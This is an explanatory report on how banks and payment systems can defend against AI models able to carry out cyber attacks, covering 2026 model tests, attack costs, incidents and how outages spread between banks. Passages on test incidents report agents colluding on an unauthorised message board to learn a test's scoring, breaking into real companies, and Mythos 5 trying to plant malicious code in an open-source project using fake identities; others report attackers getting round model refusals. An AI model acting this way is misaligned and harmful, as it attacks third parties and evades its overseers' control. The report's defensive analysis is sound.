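# Defending banks and payment systems against AI models that can carry out cyber attacks

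## Banks, payment systems and the AI models that alarmed regulators in 2026

Banks and payment systems run on software, which contains mistakes that intruders can exploit. Banks have spent decades trying to find and fix these mistakes before criminals reach them. In 2026 this became harder, because AI models could now find such mistakes with little human help and turn them into working attacks. Finance ministries and central banks treated this as a threat to the whole financial system. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, argue in *When machines attack* (2026) that the new models are a "game changer" for attackers, but that the foundations of good defence have not changed. They say banks need to do familiar things much faster and more intensively.

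### One payment, from phone to central bank

Suppose a customer in Madrid uses her phone to send €40,000 to the seller of a flat, who banks in Milan. Her bank's app runs on Apple's or Google's operating system and reaches the bank over a telecoms company's network. The bank's systems may run on servers in its own data centre or in that of a cloud provider, which rents out computing power. Software on those servers checks her identity, typically with a fingerprint or a one-time code. The bank's developers write some of this software and outside suppliers write the rest. Both build on open-source code, which volunteers and companies publish for anyone to use.

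The instruction then reaches the core ledger, the database that records what the bank owes each customer. Before the ledger reduces her balance, screening programs check the payment against her usual habits to catch fraud, and check the seller's name against sanctions lists. Analysts review whatever the programs flag. System administrators keep the ledger running and can change almost anything in it, so their passwords are very valuable to an intruder. The ledger is often the oldest software the bank owns, and may run on a mainframe, a large central computer, under a maintenance contract with the manufacturer.

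No money has left the bank at this point. The bank still has to send a payment message, and the best-known network for this is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that transmits standardised messages between financial institutions. A SWIFT message orders a payment but does not transfer the money itself. Each bank has its own connection to the network, with its own software and a small operations team, and a second employee usually has to approve large payments that a colleague has entered.

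The money moves at the central bank, where both commercial banks hold accounts. The euro area's settlement system is called T2, and the United States has Fedwire. T2 takes €40,000 from the Madrid bank's account and adds it to the Milan bank's, which makes the payment final. The Milan bank then credits the seller in its own ledger. Most smaller everyday payments go through a clearing house, which is cheaper. The clearing house adds up what the banks owe one another and settles only the difference. If the Madrid bank's customers send €10 million to Milan and €9.2 million comes back, only €0.8 million has to move. T2, Fedwire and the clearing houses are examples of financial market infrastructure, the shared systems that carry, clear or settle payments and trades for many firms. Central bank staff or private operators run these systems, which also depend on software suppliers, data centres,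 telecoms lines and electricity.

A breakdown generally does more damage the further along this chain it occurs. If the app fails, one bank's customers are inconvenienced and go to a branch. If the core ledger fails or, worse, contains false entries, the bank no longer knows what it owes to whom. If the settlement system stops, payments pile up at every bank that uses it.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

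OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and companies use it to run firewalls, the machines that decide which traffic may enter a network. For 27 years it contained a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker could use. This one allowed anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine to crash it remotely. Until the developers learned of the flaw, it was also a *zero-day*, so called because they had had no days to prepare a fix. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability to cause damage or gain unauthorised access, in this case a connection made in a way that crashes the machine. The developers have since issued a *patch*, a correction to the code, but it protects only the machines on which it is installed. A bank with a firewall on the old version would be more exposed than before, because attackers can study the patch to find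 the flaw.

The finder was Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. It was a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. Anthropic attributes its skill at security to its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. It worked as an *AI agent*, a model connected to tools so that it can plan and carry out many steps by itself. Such an agent can read a program's code, guess where it might fail, run a test and use the result to choose its next step. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Of those that Anthropic has described in detail, the model found nearly all without human steering.

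*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI models are unusually well suited to cyber attacks. An attack follows a known order of steps, and each step produces error messages, logs or code that a model can read to tell at once whether the step worked. A defender who runs a model against the bank's own systems gets the same quick feedback.

Vulnerabilities that become public normally receive a catalogue number, called a CVE ("common vulnerabilities and exposures"), and a severity score of up to 10. Scores of 9 and above count as critical. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven critical entries a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. They warn against attributing the whole rise to AI, since the software industry has grown and more people are looking for flaws.

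### Why banks are exposed

Any organisation with computers has this problem. Banks have it in an aggravated form, for reasons that follow from the way payments work.

Because settlement is final, the seller of the flat can hand over the keys knowing that the buyer cannot take the €40,000 back. The same finality also helps thieves. In February 2016, intruders in the computers of Bangladesh's central bank used its SWIFT connection to order transfers of $951 million. The orders were false, but they came from a genuine member of the network. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) puts the loss at about $81 million, of which only $15 million was recovered. The loss would have been larger if other transfers had not failed.

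American banks run decades-old programs alongside the latest technology, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. Finding a flaw in an old program is easier than fixing it. To fix it, someone has to understand the old code, design a safe correction, test it in every setting where the program runs and coordinate the release, as described in *Shaking Pandora's Box*, an analysis from Louisiana State University. Sometimes the weakness is part of the design, so a patch can't fix it and the bank has to rebuild the software.

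It has to do all this while the service runs, because customers have little to fall back on. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, reports a survey of 25 central banks published on 1 December. More than 70% thought a day-long outage at their country's biggest payment provider would seriously endanger financial stability, and 92% said offline payment methods were unavailable or available only in limited or proprietary forms. The sample is small, and one of the survey's two sponsors, Giesecke+Devrient, sells payment technology. In such an outage, wages could arrive late, automatic rent and mortgage payments could fail, and firms could be unable to pay suppliers. In February 2026 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money, hit the US payment processor BridgePay, and some shops and local governments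 could take only cash.

BridgePay's customers were not at fault, but they shared a supplier, as most banks do. Banks commonly depend on Windows, Linux, the main web browsers, a few cloud providers and SWIFT, so one flaw can expose many institutions at once. A shared supplier can also cause harm without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike knocked Microsoft systems offline, locked payroll providers' clients out of their accounts and delayed some employees' pay. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee in July that finance depends heavily on common third-party technology, so faster discovery and use of flaws could have consequences across the whole system.

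In the same letter, Bailey wrote that success in a simulated network does not show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended bank. The most advanced models still seemed to have trouble working persistently and covertly in demanding real conditions, though he would not assume that these limits will last. Aldasoro and colleagues stress that the defender has to protect every system all the time, while the attacker needs only one way in. Better tools do not remove this imbalance, so if both sides get the same model on the same day, the attacker may gain more from it.

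### How the matter reached regulators

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about fifty organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, access to the model so that they could fix their software first. On the same day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) listed the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called; Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials saw a risk to the whole financial system, and that the meeting was unrelated to the government's ongoing dispute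 with Anthropic.

The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. Four days later Bailey told an audience at Columbia University that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). That same week, finance ministers and central bankers arrived in Washington for the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings. Most had expected to discuss war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that many wanted to talk about little except Mythos. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think a framework existed for governing such models.

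Few of the Europeans in Washington had been able to try the model. One bank executive said the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's statements were true, but it was too early to know. That was a fair description of the evidence in mid-April, because most officials outside the United States were reacting to Anthropic's account of its own product, and the first independent tests, by the UK's AI Security Institute, had come out only on 13 April.

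The national meetings that followed differed in tone. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that on 22 April a group of British firms and authorities that the Bank of England convenes declared the industry ready. The next day India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of Indian banks and described the threat as unprecedented, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). On 24 April Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, brought together the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and the participants set up a working group.

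In the Financial Services Agency's transcript *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), Katayama spoke of "a threat that is already upon us" but conceded that nobody could yet tell where or how the disruption would appear. She said large companies face enormous numbers of attacks every day and had so far stayed ahead of them, but she worried about attackers with far greater abilities. She also doubted whether governments could restrict AI models with such abilities at all, since a future one might be open to everybody.

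The tone in London had changed by July, when Bailey wrote to the Treasury Committee that firms should not treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing cyber threat. He went further at the end of August, writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created after the 2008 crisis to watch for cross-border risks. He said cyber risk from frontier AI was now the "most immediate concern" facing the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

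### The models of December 2026 and the order of defence

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on cyber tests within weeks. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards meant to stop everyday users from hacking with it (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Horne describes as the first OpenAI model to reach the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The strongest models on general sale are now Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

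In April, about fifty organisations could use a model of this class. Now anyone with a paid account can use a stronger one, and the developer relies on safeguards to keep criminals from using its full abilities. Bailey notes in his letter that such safeguards are not universally reliable. He also cites expert evidence that similar abilities will eventually reach *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring.

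Banks defend themselves in an order that predates these models. International guidance from 2016 for financial market infrastructures divides the work into identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering, and Aldasoro and colleagues propose sorting AI-driven threats under the same headings. A bank first judges what the models can do to a network like its own and whether the damage could spread to other firms. It then finds and ranks the systems it must protect, since it cannot repair a server it does not know it has. Next it patches them. No bank can patch everything in time, so it must also limit how far an intruder can move from the first machine, and detect and contain intrusions within minutes if possible. Meanwhile, it must keep payments running by other means and restore clean systems.

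No single bank can do all of this work. AI companies and governments decide who may use the strongest models, and firms that use the same software have to warn one another about its flaws. Supervisors, the public authorities that check a bank's safety and can order it to act, decide how much of this is compulsory.

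## Judging what the strongest models can do to a bank's network

A bank can't safely test whether GPT-6.2 Astra could take over its network by having the model attack its live payment systems. It has to judge from tests on other networks and attacks on other victims. The most detailed tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Its testers usually switch off the developers' safeguards to measure the most a model can do, so a criminal with an ordinary account would usually get less help.

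### Single tasks and time horizons

In a capture-the-flag task, testers plant a flaw in a program or server and hide a piece of text behind it, which the model must retrieve to pass. AISI has about 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst could manage the easiest, while the hardest, the expert tasks, normally need ten years' experience in security. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Aldasoro and colleagues, citing AISI, give 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Differences this small mean little, because AISI ran each task only five times and has few expert tasks.

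The institute also uses such results to calculate a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the newer one.

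Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but the tasks are too short to measure by how much. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers measure and price a model's work. Without that limit, models succeed so often that the testers can't calculate a horizon. The human times are also rough, because experts attempted just over a third of the tasks and the testers estimated the times for the rest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined several cyber tests into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

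A bank can learn little about a break-in from any of this, because an intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. A model that does well at each step in isolation may lose track of what it has learned or get stuck halfway.

### From a weak office network to a hardened one

To test whether models can carry out whole attacks, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which a model works by itself for hours. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's April 2026 test, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview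 later succeeded in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten.

"Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial site. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial controls. The newer version was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

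Both ranges favor the attacker. The model starts with access to the network, the testers have planted the weaknesses it needs, nobody is monitoring the network, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. The testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

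Tests on a harder range, Zero Energy, answer part of that question. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models took over a network with stronger controls and no planted route in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The range, which the security firm SpecterOps helped build, imitates a company doing sensitive research. Its office, management and research systems have separate user directories, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and automated security software runs on the computers. The models started on one machine with a network connection but no password, and had to gain control of the research systems without being told how.

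*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes models that formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. The testers had not seen such behaviour on earlier ranges. The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The network was still easier to attack than a large bank's in several ways. It had no security team to investigate alerts. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked patches from September onwards, and a mistake in the router's set-up let the models reach internal machines more directly than AISI intended. In other ways the network was harder to attack than a real bank's, because it had no employees to deceive and none of the many forgotten servers and old accounts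 that build up at a bank over decades.

Private testers found a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well that model and the older GPT-5.6 Sol find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class, "Elite". Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so human ideas of difficulty may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

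Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model's preliminary results were too strong to rule out the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests the second ability on a small scale.

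### What one takeover costs

The price of an attempt affects how many people can attack and how often. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at The Last Ones. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that this many tokens from Mythos Preview cost $5,000 to $10,000, depending on how many the model writes, since those cost more than the ones it reads. The newer version succeeded in six out of ten attempts. Dividing the price of an attempt by 0.6 gives about $8,300 to $16,700 per takeover.

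Ten attempts are a small sample, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so a takeover could cost between $5,700 and $38,000.

The price of an attempt is even less certain. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cost about a fifth as much as Mythos Preview, or $1,000 to $2,000. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a cost of roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens on two earlier Opus models. This figure is probably lower because an agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, and developers charge far less for text the model has already processed. If Mythos Preview cost five times as much as those Opus models on the same basis, an attempt would cost about $425 and a takeover about $700.

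| Model and range | One attempt | Successes | One takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones (estimate of Aldasoro and colleagues) | $5,000–$10,000 | 6 of 10 | $8,300–$16,700 |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones (estimate of Aldasoro and colleagues) | $1,000–$2,000 | 3 of 10 | $3,300–$6,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy (median run) | $429 | every completed run | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy (median run) | $168 | every completed run | $168 |

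Zorz reports Zero Energy costs from actual runs, but the figures for The Last Ones are estimates based on token prices, so the cost has fallen more slowly than the table shows. Even so, $168 for a hardened network is less than half the lowest plausible figure for the weak network in the spring.

At a hypothetical $200 an hour, a human specialist would charge $4,000 for the 20 hours that The Last Ones requires, which is less than the higher estimate for Mythos Preview. Models change the supply of skilled attackers more than the cost of an attack. A criminal group would struggle to recruit 500 such specialists, but with enough money and access it could start 500 copies of a model in an afternoon.

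These sums don't measure what it would cost to breach a bank. A large bank has thousands of machines, while The Last Ones has about 20. The attacker must also get into the bank's network first, and someone may notice the intrusion. An intruder who controls the office computers must still reach the payment systems and issue orders that pass the bank's checks to move any money.

Suppose all this cut the success rate from six in ten to one in a hundred. At the estimated $5,000 to $10,000 an attempt, each success would then cost $500,000 to $1 million on average. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance, but a bank that catches the first few intruders will look harder for the next. A thief would also need helpers to launder the proceeds. Still, the thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank got away with about $81 million, so the cost of running the model is unlikely to stop an attack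 on a rich target.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Developers' safeguards and account bans will protect banks only until open-weight models catch up. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks and the previous November's Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

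DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes refused a task. The testers got round this by asking again.

A full run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The $50 to $100 that Aldasoro and colleagues give for an attack with models such as Grok or DeepSeek is also the price of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Cheap attempts that always fail are worth little on a network like this one, though they may succeed against a poorly secured victim.

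In July a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a stronger model, Kimi K3, and said it would publish the files. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one attempt, on a test network with a planted route and no defenders. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working exploit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The test included 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. Kimi K3 never got its own code to run there, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, places the model significantly below the newest frontier models.

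If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model as capable as September's GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. AISI does not make that forecast, and warns that open-weight developers may not repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3's failure on the browser flaws suggests that the lag is longer for the hardest skills. A bank that plans its defences over two or three years should still assume that open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra within that time.

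### What attackers have done with AI so far

Criminals were using weaker models well before April. *When machines attack* summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic sorted 13,873 actions using a standard catalogue of attack methods, which divides an attack into 14 stages, and found that attackers had used Claude at every stage. They most often wanted help disabling or avoiding security controls, and next most often help with preparations such as setting up fake websites. They also increasingly used Claude after entering a system, when an intruder has to plan and adapt.

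Anthropic classed 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the next six. It attributes the rise to AI, which lets less skilled people attempt more serious attacks. But the sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and a change in how it looks for misuse could also change the percentage. The study ends before Anthropic gave anyone outside the company access to Mythos Preview.

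The clearest case comes from Mexico, where one attacker broke into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and took more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. *When machines attack* retells the account of Gambit Security, the security company that investigated. The attacker relied on two commercial products, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Code, whose cheapest subscription costs around $20 a month. Claude Code carried out about 75% of the remote hacking. Claude questioned or refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals.

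The attacker directed the campaign throughout and entered several of the agencies by hand. The models mainly added speed and volume. They turned raw data from hundreds of servers into a list of promising targets, work that would normally occupy a team of analysts. Patches, new passwords or a better-divided network would have removed many of the weaknesses.

Officials have since seen more such attacks. In September the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of patches that software makers were issuing. By 24 November it was reporting a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had hit organisations in several sectors with software that lets an AI agent run an attack, though its makers had designed it for legitimate security testing. The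 NCSC found that attackers combine this software with cheap open models, or with closed models that they buy access to from illegal resellers. They reportedly used one such tool, Artex, in an attack on the European Commission.

No bank is among the named victims in these cases, and none of the accounts confirms that an attacker used AI to break into a bank or a payment system. This is weak evidence that banks and payment systems are safe, because victims may not know what tools an intruder used. Aldasoro and colleagues also point out that breach data are incomplete, partly because attackers do not report themselves.

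### When test models attacked real companies

Some of the strongest evidence about defended systems came by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents through a cybersecurity test when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Unlike the targets on any cyber range until then, Hugging Face was a working company with its own security. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

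Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems in tests over the summer. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

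AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in the institute's own testing. AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. General monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of the 19 actions, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm.

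An attack of this kind would bypass most of a bank's own defences, because malicious code in a popular open-source project would arrive as a routine update from a trusted source. One careful person prevented that here, and AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had, though every action was simulated.

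All these models had a difficult security task, and many had their safeguards switched off, so their situation was very different from that of an agent that sorts a bank's invoices. But the incidents show that a bank can face an attack that no criminal ordered.

### A step change, or old weaknesses found faster?

Security specialists disagree about how much all this changes. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, tells every organisation in its summary that the risk calculation has changed. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers benefit most, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers do. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes something, but a bank can't let an experimental agent reconfigure its live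 payment systems.

The opposing view is that most victims fall to stolen passwords and flaws they should have fixed long ago, and that AI mainly helps attackers find these sooner. Much of the evidence comes from the same agency, the NCSC. In the attacks it described on 24 November, none of the weaknesses was new, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacks. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in early November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find at enormous scale. He did not think AI had produced new ways to attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects attackers to keep their present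 goals and pursue them faster and more efficiently.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different models. Claims of a step change come from tests of the strongest models with their safeguards off. The reassuring evidence comes from real attacks, in which criminals mostly use open models that are months behind, or whatever closed model they can access illegally. Today's attacks are therefore a good guide to what a bank will face this winter, but not to what it will face in 2028. The sceptics are right that banks should start with exposed passwords and unpatched servers, which let in the Mexican attacker and most of the test models. A bank that has not fixed these gains little from preparing for more sophisticated attacks.

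Zero Energy suggests that dealing with them will not be enough. Its designers had followed much of the standard advice, but two models still got through. Nobody was monitoring the network. GPT-6.2 Astra spent a median of 15.4 hours experimenting on protected machines, which would have given an alert security team many chances to notice. With GPT-6 Astra, released only two months earlier, the team would have had 42.6 hours.

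## Judging whether one attack could spread through the financial system

An attack on one firm threatens the financial system only when it keeps other firms from doing their own business or makes people doubt firms that weren't attacked. If a thief steals €50 million from a large bank, the bank's capital absorbs the loss, its customers keep their deposits there, and other banks keep trading with it. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, reports that most cyber incidents in finance have stayed local in this way (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026).

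### How an attack on one firm reaches others

Banks that depend on the same supplier or software can fail together. Suppose each of five large banks has a 1% chance in any year of an attack that stops it for a day. If the attacks are independent, attackers will stop two or more of them in about one year in a thousand, and almost never on the same day. If the 1% chance applies instead to a supplier that all five need, all five will stop together in one year in a hundred.

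Sometimes a supplier shuts down its own service to protect itself from an attack. In March 2020, ransomware hit Finastra, which provides payment services to banks. Finastra responded by disconnecting its servers, which left some customers without access to payments, according to *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee.

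Given enough time, a bank can replace most suppliers, but not the system in which it settles with other banks, because that system is useful only if the other banks are in it. Even where a substitute exists, the extra load may be hard to handle. Large banks in the United States send many payments through CHIPS, a private clearing house that settles only the differences between what banks owe each other. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if a system of this kind stopped and the banks sent the same payments through Fedwire, the banks would have to process extra payments worth about three times their reserves, the money they hold at the central bank.

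Major payment systems have already failed without being attacked. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a 2026 International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, gives two examples of technical problems that spread to core markets: the February 2025 outage of the euro area's TARGET services, which include T2, and a 2023 fault in CHAPS, the British system for large payments.

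An attack that falsifies a bank's records may do more harm than one that stops its computers. After a stoppage, the bank will know what it owes once the computers restart, but if an intruder has altered the ledger, it has to work out which balances are correct. Backups help only if they are older than the intrusion, and financial firms took more than half a year on average to notice a breach, according to 2020 IBM figures cited by Eisenbach and colleagues. The worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, as Martin describes it, is an attack on financial infrastructure that overwrites the data on hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw money on a large scale.

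Withdrawals can spread the harm to banks that were not attacked. In an ordinary bank run, customers hurry because the first in the queue get their money and the last may not. A cyber attack can weaken that motive, since nobody can withdraw from a bank whose systems are down. But customers of other banks may still rush to withdraw because they don't know whether their own bank has the same flaw, and the bank may not know either. Attackers can add to the doubt with forged recordings and invented news, which AI makes easy to produce in bulk.

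### Three banks, one of which cannot pay

Money can also get stuck, because banks count on the day's incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. Suppose banks A, B and C each start the day with 100 in their accounts at the central bank. Each bank pays each of the others 60 in the morning and 60 in the afternoon. On a normal day, every bank pays out 240 and takes in 240, so all three finish with 100.

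One night an intruder disables bank A's payment software. A can still receive money, because the central bank credits its account automatically, but it can't send any. In the morning B pays out 120 and receives only the 60 from C, so its balance falls from 100 to 40. The same happens to C. In the afternoon B and C each owe another 120 and expect only 60, so each is 20 short.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
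|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After the morning | 220 | 40 | 40 |
| After the afternoon, if B and C made every payment | 340 | −20 | −20 |

The three balances still add up to 300, but most of the money is now in the one account from which nobody can send it. B and C have 40 each. If the central bank allows no overdrafts and each payment has to go through whole, they can't send anything in the afternoon, not even the 60 they owe each other, though those two payments would cancel out. A shortage of 40 therefore holds up payments of 240, and the central bank could release them all by lending 20 each to B and C.

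The outcome depends as much on what B and C know as on how much money they have. If they learn at noon that A can't send payments, they can withhold what they owe A, offset what they owe each other and finish the day with 40 each. But if B only suspects that something is wrong and stops paying everyone, C has 40, owes 120 and receives nothing. C is then 80 short instead of 20, and the extra 60 is entirely due to B's decision to stop paying.

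A longer outage is much harder to cover. B and C each lose 120 a day to A, and on the first day their opening balances cover all but 20 of that. By the end of the second day each is 140 short, so the central bank would have to lend 280 in total, seven times as much as on the first day.

### The same exercise with real payments

Eisenbach and colleagues ran this exercise on Fedwire's records for 2018, when banks sent about $2.8 trillion through it on an average day. The five most active banks sent nearly half of that. For each day of the year, the economists deleted all the payments sent by one of the five, and no others, then recalculated how much each bank would have held that evening. They call the attacked bank a "liquidity black hole". Like bank A, it keeps receiving payments, because Fedwire completes each one as soon as it gets the sender's instruction, whether or not the recipient's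 computers are working.

The study counted a bank as impaired if its evening balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. A standard deviation measures how much the balance usually varies. A bank that normally held $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, would count as impaired if its balance fell to $7.9 billion, even though it would be far from running out of money.

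On average, an attack on one of the five impaired only 6% of the other institutions, but these were mostly big ones and held 38% of the assets of all banks apart from the one attacked. In the version later published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the figure at 31%. The more detailed results come from the earlier version, so they may also be somewhat high. Both percentages describe the share of assets held by banks that would run low on cash, not the share of assets that those banks would lose.

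An attacker can choose a day when an attack would do more harm, whereas an accident happens on a random day. Published research has identified dates when payments peak, and an attack on one of them would do about 11% more harm than on an average day. An intruder who had watched the target bank's payments and waited for a heavy day could do about 25% more harm than average. On the worst day the harm would be 63% greater, though an outsider could hardly pick that day in advance.

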